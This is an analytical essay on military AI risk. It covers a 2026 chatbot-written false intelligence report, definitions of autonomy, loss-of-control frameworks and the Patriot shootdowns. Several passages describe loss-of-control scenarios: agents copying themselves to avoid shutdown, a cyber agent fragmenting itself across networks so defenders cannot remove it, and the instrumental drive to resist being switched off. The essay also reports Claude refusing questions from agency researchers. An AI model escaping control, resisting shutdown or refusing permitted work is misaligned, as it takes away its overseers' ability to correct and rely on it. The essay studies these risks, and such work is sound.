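# Military AI Risks, Robot-Uprising Scenarios, and When to Address Smarter-than-Human Systems

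## The three questions and the terms they use

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is the software that armed forces use to recognise targets, advise commanders, guide weapons and, increasingly, do staff work such as writing reports. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report wrongly placed parts for a nuclear weapons programme on board. An analyst had written the report with a chatbot's help. The incident involved a chatbot's mistake that people believed until shortly before the boarding, rather than a machine rebelling.

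Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports CNN's conclusion from the episode that people who make momentous decisions on false information are a more immediate danger than AI "going out of control". Defence analysts often say something similar. They see the dangers of military AI as practical ones (misidentified targets, over-trusted software, accidental escalation) and consider the machine revolt of films like *The Terminator* irrelevant.

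That claim combines three questions. Do the risks of military AI differ in kind from loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes? Do stories of robot uprisings distort people's judgement of AI? When should people start working on the risks from AI systems more capable than today's?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. If films have badly skewed what generals and voters fear, that would explain where a fear came from, but the fear could still be correct. Even if misidentified targets have nothing in common with loss of control, whether work on loss of control should begin this year would still depend on how long the work takes and how soon the systems arrive.

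### How the contrast arose

The military computer network that turns on humanity in *The Terminator* (1984) became the standard picture of a robot uprising. The policy debate came much later. The US Department of Defense issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons in November 2012. In *Robots That Kill*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch recalls that about eight non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. Governments spoke of "lethal autonomous weapon systems", and the campaigners wanted a name the public would understand. On 21 January 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described "The Terminator Conundrum" at the Brookings Institution. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he asked what happens when a machine able to kill has AI behind it, and how anyone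 would know what was in its "mind". He also said that he would let a weapon learn a target's signature and identify the target, but that the decision to attack belonged to a human, so his conundrum was at least as much about who decides as about revolt. By September he was calling Terminator-style autonomy "a decade or so away", according to Mulrine Grobe (2016), in *Pentagon is worrying about 'Terminator' coming true. Seriously*. Reynolds (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that officials' talk of Terminators may hide the more mundane uses of AI in targeting, intelligence analysis and command.

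### Where AI enters military work

Militaries use AI in weapons, in software that advises people, and in general-purpose chatbots for desk work.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that a soldier launches over a stretch of road, and that then strikes any vehicle matching a stored pattern, is an autonomous weapon, but a drone whose pilot watches the camera and releases the missile is not. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the US definition depends on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is, and that international forums have no agreed definition.

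Many other terms compete with this definition. Just Security roughly equates the academic phrase "human in the loop" with what the Pentagon calls a semi-autonomous weapon, and "human on the loop" with a weapon that an operator supervises. People often use phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" interchangeably, which makes it hard to tell what a government has promised when it promises one of them. The American definition may also change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

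The 2012 directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists causes of failure including human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks.

A decision-support system recommends targets, assessments or actions to a person who decides. For example, a program might rank the buildings on a map by how likely each is to hide a rocket launcher, and leave the decision to strike to an officer. Reynolds puts the Pentagon's Project Maven roughly in this category because it gathers and analyses data that will shape lethal decisions and was not designed to be a superintelligent soldier.

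The typical weakness here is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Examples include a driver who follows the navigation system onto a closed road and an officer who approves the top-ranked building because the software has usually been right. Requiring human approval protects against errors only to the extent that the person checks the output. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in nuclear command systems, and in the sensors and intelligence systems around them, may also give leaders false confidence in what they think they know.

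General-purpose models are the most recent addition to military AI. Developers train a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, for many tasks, and others then adapt it to particular uses. One model can summarise a contract, write code and read a ship's manifest. The Pentagon offers its staff such models through a platform called GenAI.mil. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* lists research, document formatting and the analysis of video and imagery among the platform's advertised uses. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* cites the Pentagon's own count of more than 1.3 million users within five months.

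These models deserve their own category because their users decide what they are for. An analyst who asks a chatbot to identify a cargo is using an office tool for decision support, whether or not anyone has tested it for that. According to Ynetnews, US officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. Some suppliers distinguish between uses. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the military use them to develop autonomous weapons, and that the government briefly banned the company.

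Errors in any of these places can contribute to inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more severe although no side intended it to. In the Council on Foreign Relations episode, Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, gives an example that did not involve AI. Early in the Second World War, a German bomber got lost at night and hit central London by mistake. Churchill had Berlin bombed in response, and Hitler then launched the Blitz.

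### What counts as loss of control

Loss of control, in the sense given above, would occur if an AI agent copied itself to outside servers when its operators tried to switch it off, leaving them no way to stop it. The chatbot in the ship case was far from this, since anyone could have closed the window or ignored the answer.

In the expert literature, the phrase mostly has a similar sense, with differences that matter for the first question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it only for scenarios in which general-purpose systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such a scenario would require systems with capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. According to the report, experts disagree about how likely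 and how severe these scenarios are.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two routes to loss of control: AI systems may actively undermine the measures that restrain them, or people may passively cede control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the passive route as delegating important decisions to AI under competitive pressure and out of strong trust in its judgement. This should concern the defence analysts, whose own list of problems includes over-trusted software. A headquarters might hand over more and more of its target selection because its rivals are faster and its officers trust the software too readily, until no one on the staff could take the work back. It would then have drifted toward loss of control as well.

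*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses a much wider sense of loss of control. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, control comes in degrees, and people can lose some of it to AI far below the smarter-than-human level. One of the failures the paper describes is distorted sensing, where the decision-maker gets a false picture of the surroundings, and the ship report fits that description well. The framework is good for tracing how things go wrong. But it makes nearly every serious military mishap a partial loss of control, so the definition itself settles whether the two differ in kind. The narrower sense leaves that question open, but it is disputed whether that sense covers the passive cases.

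The usual explanation for why a machine would resist correction involves instrumental goals, which are aims that a system pursues because they help with almost any other aim. Avoiding shutdown is one example. A system that keeps a delivery fleet on time and a system that proves theorems will both do worse at their tasks if somebody switches them off, so both have a reason to avoid it, even if they have no hatred or other feelings about people.

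The worry grows as AI becomes more capable. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though forecasters define the term in different ways. A single such system could keep a firm's accounts, write its software and draft its contracts about as well as trained staff. A smarter-than-human system, or superintelligence, outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Even leading mathematicians and the best military planners would do better to ask it than to rely on themselves.

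An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. An engineered plague that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, but a war that killed millions and left survivors able to rebuild would not. Loss of control would not necessarily be existential, because the hypothesised scenarios vary widely in severity. A large enough war might also cause an existential catastrophe without any machine acting against human instructions.

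### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

People who argue about priorities often call military accidents "near-term" and loss of control "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that other writers defined the two labels inconsistently. One author defined near-term issues by timing, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced.

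The labels "near-term" and "long-term" blur three distinctions: when a harm occurs, how capable the system must be to cause it, and how certain the harm is. Prunkl and Whittlestone add a fourth, extremity, meaning the scale of the harm. All four are matters of degree, and in practice they don't always go together. An unjust algorithm already in use could entrench an inequality for generations. Present technology could also produce a false intelligence report that set off a war between nuclear powers. Such a war would rank among the worst events in history, so the label "near-term" understates its scale.

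Since 2020, timing and capability have become harder to treat as a single distinction. The paper's "long-term" cluster combines the two, covering issues that arise far into the future because of large advances in AI. By 2026, the Singapore Consensus could cite early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed, general-purpose systems are "an imminent concern". If that is right, a risk may be near, depend on systems more capable than today's and still be quite uncertain, so neither of the old labels fits it.

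This confusion has already led to at least one argument in which the two sides addressed different questions. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case that superhuman AI could be an existential threat, citing a survey in which few experts expected such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case did not assume an early arrival. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important the problem is and whether anyone can usefully work on it today. They see the same doubt about the usefulness of present work in the computer scientist Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

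A defender of the labels can fairly answer that the dimensions are correlated. Prunkl and Whittlestone concede that anyone looking for the largest harms will often have to accept speculative ones. The two labels are serviceable as a rough guide to who works on what.

They are poor guides for deciding when to act because they leave out lead time, the number of years between the start of safety or policy work and its first usable results. If a treaty takes ten years to negotiate and bring into force, and states will need it in 2035, talks that open in 2026 are already late. It can therefore make sense to start work now on a distant harm, and it may not make sense to start on a harm due next year if nothing started today would be ready in time.

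### What each kind of evidence can settle

We can use argument to work out whether two risks share a cause and what else a person must believe to rank one above the other, but not how often either risk occurs.

Accident records and wartime cases come closer to that, since they prove that a failure can happen and sometimes reveal each step of it. But they are a skewed sample, because armed forces keep much of what goes wrong secret. The ship case became public through unnamed sources, and CNN could not establish which chatbot the analyst had used or what the ship was carrying. Records also cannot cover machines that nobody has built. As long as smarter-than-human systems do not exist, people who worry about takeovers by them and people who do not would both expect to find none on record, so the absence of such cases does not favor either side.

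Researchers can run a simulated crisis many times and change one detail at a time, which is impossible in a real war. But they see only how a model behaves in a game, without the commanders and second thoughts involved in a real decision. Simulations are therefore better for comparing models, or instructions to models, than for predicting wars.

Tests of general-purpose models provide evidence about two of the three conditions in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They can show that a system can get round a restriction and, with enough repetition, how often it does so in a given set-up. The remaining condition, opportunity, depends on where people deploy the system and with what permissions. Incidents outside the laboratory provide more evidence about opportunity, but nobody can estimate a rate from a handful of them without also counting the runs in which nothing happened.

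Studies of fiction can show whether a film changes what its viewers fear or whether officials borrow its language, but not that the fear is mistaken. Forecasts of smarter-than-human systems record what informed people expect and how widely they disagree, and can eventually be checked against events. Even an accurate arrival date would not fully answer the third question, because the right time to start also depends on how long the work would take and what it would divert from other problems.

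## The argument that military AI danger is a practical problem of its own

Defence analysts who set the machine revolt aside rarely write their reasoning out in full. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The harms of military AI come from software that is brittle, that people misuse or that they trust too much. (Brittle software works well in familiar conditions and fails badly outside them.)
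2. Loss of control requires a system with general ability, persistent goals and the power to resist correction.
3. The systems that armed forces have fielded lack these traits.
4. So the dangers of military AI differ in kind from loss of control.

"Differ in kind" has to mean that the harm comes about in a different way, and on that reading the conclusion follows well enough. But the premises don't establish how large either harm might be or which should be funded first, and people who use the argument often conclude that "different" means "more important". The premise about fielded systems also depends on when it is assessed, so anyone who accepted it in 2017 has to reassess it in 2026.

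### The argument's proponents, and what has dated

JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, made the argument in a January 2017 study sponsored by the Defense Department, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*. Its central point, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, is that "autonomy" has two meanings. It can mean freedom of will or action, which people have and an AGI would have, or the ability to follow a possibly complicated set of rules in response to sensor readings, which is close to "automatic". A missile that homes in on a radar signal is autonomous only in the second sense. The study therefore concluded that existing weapons with some autonomy were "in no sense a step–not even a small step" towards machines that set their own goals.

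According to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, the scientists called the supposed existential threats from AI at best "uninformed" and traced them to dire predictions about one small research area, AGI. They had heard only unclassified briefings, mostly from academics. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, told Motherboard he agreed that existential threats were unlikely in the near term, but he still wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons.

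The distinction between the two meanings of autonomy still holds in 2026, and so does the claim about weapons, if we apply it to homing missiles and to drones that recognise tanks. The claim about the pace of research does not. ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity* quotes JASON as seeing "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI to match the one in AI. Nine years later, the Pentagon offers its own staff general-purpose models. People can reasonably dispute whether these come close to AGI, but the field is clearly moving. JASON's advice depended on the claim that it was not. The group wrote that the Pentagon should invest only modestly in AGI and recognise that it was "not currently a rapidly advancing area". That advice now needs a different justification.

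JASON's engineering criticism has held up much better. The group found that AI researchers had not systematically addressed reliability, maintainability or resistance to attack. It described deep neural networks, the layered software behind most modern AI, as "almost unknowably intricate" and said people have little feel for how they fail. It thought this might keep the military from using them, especially in lethal systems.

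Elsa Kania, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the case from a strategic perspective in *Great Power Competition and the AI Revolution* (2017). She called superintelligence "a relatively distant possibility" and argued that AI's present limitations could cause trouble sooner than its power or questions of controllability. She wanted readers to consider uncontroversial uses as well as weapons. An algorithm that reads satellite images might mistake something harmless for a threat, or a translation program might garble a crucial intercept, and the error would then reach a commander. The false report about the Chinese ship in 2026 arose in almost the same way, but from a chatbot rather than a translation program. Her description of AI as "far from intelligent" was fair in September 2017 but is too strong now, although systems still make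 mistakes that no human would make.

James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, applied the argument to nuclear policy in a chapter of *The 2019 UK PONI Papers*, a collection by researchers on nuclear issues. He thought that visions of superintelligent machines resisting human control drew attention away from more urgent problems, chiefly that AI would speed up conventional war and make inadvertent escalation more likely, with human and machine errors compounding each other. He described AI as "unpredictable, brittle, inflexible and inexplicable". "Inflexible" fits worst today, since flexibility is the main attraction of general-purpose models, but the other three adjectives still apply.

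Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, explains how brittleness turns into harm. People see a machine do one task well, he says in a podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and assume it will do a closely related task well too. Some early users of partly automated cars saw them keep to their lanes, assumed they drove safely, and died when the cars hit barriers or parked vehicles. War makes this worse because the enemy tries to create situations that are unfamiliar to the machine. Scharre also distinguishes between tasks that AI can learn and tasks that are hard for it. With a good enough collection of images, software would probably be better than people at telling whether a man in a dark alley is holding a rifle or a rake. Deciding whether a man with a rifle is an enemy fighter is harder, because it takes judgement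 and knowledge of local custom and of what he did an hour ago.

Scharre expects a few isolated autonomous weapons within five to ten years, wider use after fifteen to twenty, and combat too fast for people to manage only after thirty or forty. He makes an exception for cyberspace. Physical weapons may already be ahead of this timetable. Simon Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* reports that, by the Ukrainian defence ministry's count in August 2026, over 70 different systems based on AI or computer vision were helping its troops hit targets. Some let a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the link to the operator. Whether such a drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on whether a person chose the target before the link broke.

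Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, makes the most recent version of this argument. He says an AI takeover would require today's systems to become generally intelligent, develop independent goals and gain control over the physical world, all of which are unproven steps. A machine that is wrong but trusted can cause harm without any of them. He adds that long-term questions about advanced AI should not be dismissed, so his argument is about where to direct attention.

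Counting steps is a sound but limited way to compare likelihoods. If, to use invented numbers, each of Thorne's three steps had a one-in-three chance once the previous step had happened, the whole chain would have a chance of about 4% (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3). That is far less likely than another false intelligence report, which is close to certain, but it would still be alarming for an event that might end human control of the future. The comparison with ordinary error therefore depends on the actual probabilities, which Thorne does not give.

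### Shared causes

Critics can point out that the two dangers share causes, such as opacity. Scharre imagines an AI system that reports a 70% chance of an enemy attack. If its operators ask why, its explanation may not match what happened inside the network. A researcher trying to find out whether a model has a hidden goal faces the same problem.

Badly specified objectives are another cause that military AI danger and loss of control share. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack from indicators such as the stocks in blood banks. According to Scharre, the KGB judged its agents on whether they brought in information, so they fed the system bogus reports. Moscow needed accurate reports, but agents were rewarded simply for reporting. People who worry about loss of control fear that an AI system might similarly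 learn in training to satisfy the measure its developers chose without doing what they wanted.

Another danger is haste. Scharre recalls Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, asking what the United States should do if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster. Armies under this pressure will hand over decisions to machines before they are comfortable doing so. Companies racing to build more capable models have the same incentive to cut testing short.

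A defender of the argument can accept all of this and keep the conclusion, because problems with a shared cause can still need different solutions. Smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease, but doctors treat them differently. When engineers find out why a classifier mistakes buses for missile launchers, they can retrain it, but a system that resists correction would interfere with the retraining. Greater capability should also reduce the classifier's mistakes, but it would make a system with the wrong goal harder to stop.

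I find this reply convincing about treatment and much less so about prevention.

Better ways to inspect neural networks, clearer objectives and less hurried deployment would reduce both dangers. Progress in AI does not eliminate over-trust. The drivers in Scharre's example relaxed because the car usually performed well.

### General-purpose models in defence work

JASON wrote about weapons, but the software now spreading fastest through defence ministries consists of general-purpose models, which have a good deal of general ability. The analyst in the ship case used one. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that Anthropic was at one point the only AI firm cleared for confidential military use. If "fielded military systems" includes the programs analysts use, the premise that such systems lack general ability was true in 2017 but no longer is.

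The reply is that loss of control requires all three traits together, and general ability is only one of them. A chatbot that drafts a report and then stops has no aim that lasts beyond the conversation and no power to resist correction. The ship case fits the premise about software that people trust too much.

The analysts' premise holds for chatbots but less well for agents, which are models that developers connect to other software so that they can pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. An agent keeps its goal for as long as the task lasts, and its permissions determine how much it can do to keep going. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on how long each deployed system pursues a goal and what it can access. The same model may summarise documents in one deployment and administer a network in another, and only the first deployment clearly satisfies the premise.

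### Cyber agents that copy themselves

Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar of the Australian National University dispute what looks like the argument's safest claim, that loss of control lies far beyond present technology. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes fully autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyber operations for a state. They think AI safety researchers and military ethicists have both overlooked these agents. In their view, the safety researchers write about superintelligence in vague terms and leave out the steps by which a misaligned system would cause damage, while the ethicists write about physical weapons.

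Dubber and Lazar agree with the defence analysts about those physical weapons. They compare a rogue armed drone to an industrial accident, because the harm it can do is limited by its need for fuel, ammunition and maintenance. Software doesn't need these supplies, and an agent that copied itself across the world's networks would survive the loss of any one machine. It could also split its model into pieces, store each piece in several places and restore any that defenders removed. The defenders would have to find every piece, and might never know whether they had.

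Dubber and Lazar give two reasons a state would build such an agent. First, a state can coerce others by threatening their electricity, fuel and water, so military agents would probably target infrastructure. Second, a cyber agent could serve as a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically after an attack has killed a country's leaders or cut them off. That would appeal to small states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Both reasons give governments an incentive to field agents before fully testing them.

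To assess feasibility, they use a standard seven-stage model of a cyberattack, from reconnaissance to the final action against the target. They found that by 2025, specialised AI tools could complete the first six stages with little or no human help. They called the last stage the weakest link, because there an agent must decide for itself what to do inside a messy real network. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a complete agent. Models have since advanced, and by October 2026 a group of former US officials was citing the Pentagon's interest in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber capabilities. The 2025 account of the weakest link should therefore not be read as a description of current systems.

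The paper answers several objections. Dubber and Lazar respond to the claim that autonomous agents are too fragile by arguing that network traffic follows published rules and is much easier for software to read than a battlefield, and that the WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 did more than $14 billion of damage without any ability to adapt. They also reject the objection that large models would be detected when they moved, because thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from well-resourced organisations without timely detection. States could not easily verify an international ban, because revealing a cyber weapon usually makes it useless.

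A defender of the practical view still has two good replies. First, the paper shows that the parts exist and that states have a motive to assemble them, but not that the assembled system would work. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that a model spread over distant machines would suffer from delays and limited bandwidth, and that a reliable planning module was only "a technical possibility" in 2025. Second, they criticise safety researchers for showing only that a disaster is conceivable, but their own case, though more concrete, also contains no estimate of likelihood.

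The other reply is that a cyber agent that attacks power stations on a government's orders is serving the government's goals and working as designed. If its makers also designed it to replicate, its persistence is part of that design. The NotPetya worm had no goals of its own, yet nobody could recall it after its release.

This point about motive is fair, but it doesn't support the conclusion. An agent that kept attacking after its own government tried to call it off would be a case of loss of control, whether it had discovered how to replicate on its own or its programmers had built in that ability. It would also be a practical military problem made from ordinary components. The argument's conclusion therefore holds for a drone with a faulty classifier but not for a replicating cyber agent. Policy has been slow to reflect this difference. Kania noted in 2017 that the Pentagon's 2012 directive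 on autonomous weapons did not apply to systems for cyberspace operations.

### Ordinary error and nuclear weapons

In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on watch outside Moscow, saw a warning that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He had minutes to decide what to report. Petrov knew that the satellite system was new, and he thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing. According to Scharre in the 80,000 Hours interview, Petrov put the odds of a real attack at even and reported a malfunction anyway. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the warning.

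The danger in this story came from a machine's error, not a rebellion. A person declined to trust the machine. If he had trusted it, the consequences could have been as bad as almost any described in the literature on superintelligence.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Johnson argues that conventional weapons improved by AI can threaten an opponent's nuclear forces, particularly where those forces are close to conventional ones or share equipment with them. If a country uses AI to find and hit mobile missile launchers that it believes carry conventional warheads, but some carry nuclear ones, the other government loses part of its deterrent and has to decide quickly whether to use the rest. Scharre doubts that anyone could disarm a nuclear power this way, since the attacker would need to find nearly every submarine and mobile launcher at once. But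 he thinks a government that merely felt exposed might build more weapons or launch early.

Defence analysts reply that governments know about this danger and have begun to limit it. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France have made similar statements. AI might even help reduce the danger. Scharre suggests training a system to list reasons an alarm might be false, so that officers under pressure can check them.

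These promises cover the decision to launch but do much less about the information a president uses to make it, so a president could still order a launch because of a machine's mistake. Nobody has data on what a real surprise nuclear attack looks like, so nobody can properly test a system designed to recognise one, and software tends to perform badly in situations unlike those it was trained on.

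This objection is compatible with the difference in kind. Johnson himself holds the practical view, and the danger he has in mind is nuclear escalation. His objection is to the unstated assumption that a practical danger is a limited one.

### Mechanism and severity

We can separate the two ideas by asking whether a disaster came from error or misuse, or from a system pursuing its own ends, and whether the harm was local or civilisation-wide, as it would be in a general nuclear war.

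| | Local harm | Civilisational harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Error or misuse** | US Patriot batteries shoot down two allied aircraft in 2003 after operators accept a misclassification | A government believes a false missile warning like the one of 1983 and launches its nuclear weapons |
| **A system pursuing its own ends** | A software agent copies itself to a second server to avoid shutdown, and its operators find the copy and delete it | A smarter-than-human system gains control of vital infrastructure and nobody can switch it off |

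The Patriot shootdowns, which Thorne recounts, are the only entry in the table that happened; the others are illustrations. "Practical" describes the upper row and "existential" describes the worst events in the right-hand column, so a disaster can be both. Saying that the dangers of military AI are practical and not existential wrongly treats the two categories as mutually exclusive.

The table simplifies in at least two ways. Severity is a matter of degree, and a nuclear war could be civilisational without being existential. Military cyber agents also don't fit neatly into the table. Dubber and Lazar claim only that these agents could be catastrophic, and they use the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami to illustrate the lower end of that term. An agent that carries out a government's orders after the government has withdrawn them belongs partly in each row.

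In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh divides the risks in the right-hand column into decisive and accumulative existential risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt event, typically a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller, connected disruptions, such as manipulation that erodes trust, security failures, and economic instability. A society may survive each disruption, but together they weaken its ability to recover, until a shock it would once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

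Military errors fit this picture easily. Over ten years of false reports, each caught late, two rival governments might gradually stop believing each other's explanations. Another report might then arrive during a crisis over something else. No single report was an existential threat, and someone studying any one of them would have classified it as a local harm. The weakness of the accumulative hypothesis is that it must explain why damage keeps accumulating when societies also repair themselves and near misses sometimes lead to hotlines and better procedures. Without some way to distinguish accumulation from ordinary trouble, almost any harm could count as contributing to the end of civilisation.

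In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen make the more modest claim that existing AI could make known dangers such as nuclear war more likely, even if AGI is never built. It could do this, for instance, by damaging the information people rely on or by changing the balance of power between states. AI would then be a risk factor, which raises the probability of a catastrophe without being one itself, as high blood pressure raises the probability of a stroke.

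Small increases of this sort add up over time. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year and that faulty AI in warning and intelligence systems raised it to 1.2%. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one war would rise from about 39% to about 45%. An analyst who fixed the software would reduce a civilisational risk through practical work. The increase would be hard to measure, however, since nobody knows the yearly chance of nuclear war that precisely.

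### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, a company known for warning about the long-run dangers of AI, fought the US military over a practical one. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but the company would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. It said current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, a concern similar to JASON's in 2017.

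Anthropic's stand on reliability is a useful counterexample to the idea that worry about superintelligence crowds out worry about brittle software. If it did, Anthropic ought to be among the last companies to take such a stand. But it is only one company, and a firm in a contract dispute has a strong incentive to give the reason most likely to persuade military officials. Its statement is therefore better evidence that the two concerns are compatible than evidence of how Anthropic ranks them.

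When negotiations broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a company's products out of defence contracts. He issued the formal determination on 3 March 2026, under two laws. Anthropic sued over both and has so far won one case and lost the other.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March and ruled against it in August. She found that it was invalid under the statute and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply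 Chain Security Act of 2018.

The appeals court's reasoning also depended on reliability, in a different sense. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by another law firm, Steptoe, explains that the government presented evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Anthropic had also asserted that a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. The department feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. The court found that fear reasonable and did not require any hostile intent on Anthropic's part. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment.

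Anthropic feared that an obedient model would pick the wrong target, while the Pentagon feared that a capable model would not obey. The Pentagon's fear is about control but hardly about revolt, because a refusal that a developer has trained into a model is a disagreement between the customer and the supplier. Still, a defence ministry has now argued in court that it cannot depend on an AI system to follow orders in wartime, so it would be odd for it to treat controllability as science fiction.

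The ruling may also affect how much care other suppliers take. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former senior officials, including Avril Haines and Susan Rice, asked the court on 20 October to reconsider. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department dislikes could lead to a designation. If they are right, the penalty adds to the competitive pressure to rush, which makes both ordinary accidents and loss of control more likely. The government argues that a military cannot build its operations around software whose maker may object to them.

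By mid-October, Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration urged the judges on 18 November to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, based on its record in three earlier cases. In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and contractors who rely on Claude for federal work risk breaching their contracts. The Pentagon has been moving to other suppliers regardless. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said in June that the department was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Anthropic's technology, according to MeriTalk.

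## What military accidents and recent wars show

The defence analysts' first premise, that military AI does harm when software is brittle or when people misuse or over-trust it, can be tested against accident records. The oldest cases involve no machine learning, but they are relevant because investigators documented some of them thoroughly, and because the people in them had to decide whether to believe a machine's conclusion, as an officer reading a chatbot's answer does today.

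### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that connects a radar, a computer and a set of missile launchers. The computer classifies whatever the radar tracks. Depending on the mode, it then recommends a launch to the operator or launches by itself unless the operator stops it. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base. The British board of inquiry, whose findings came out in 2004, reconstructed the sequence:

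1. The Tornado's transponder, which answers coded radio queries from friendly forces, was not working, probably because of a power fault.
2. As the aircraft descended, the Patriot computer compared its path with a stored profile for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The profile was broad because it had to cover many countries' missiles, and the Tornado fitted it.
3. The battery queried the transponder and got no answer.
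4. The operators now saw what looked like a missile heading for their own radar, and they had about a minute to act. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the airspace around them.
5. They fired, and the missile killed both men aboard.

The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The Army had trained the crew to recognise generic threats but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

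Ten days later a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, an American pilot flying a Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018) how a false ballistic missile track appeared on the operators' screens, probably because of interference between radars. The operators received an order to ready their launchers in case the threat was real. Nobody ordered a launch, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. Unlike the crew that shot down the Tornado, who had accepted a wrong classification, these operators had lost track of what their system would do.

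In January 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It criticised procedures that were largely automatic and training that taught operators to trust the software. Such procedures made sense against the heavy missile attacks the designers had prepared for, but in Iraq Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The task force estimated that, with some 60 batteries operating, there were potentially millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very low error rate was likely to kill somebody.

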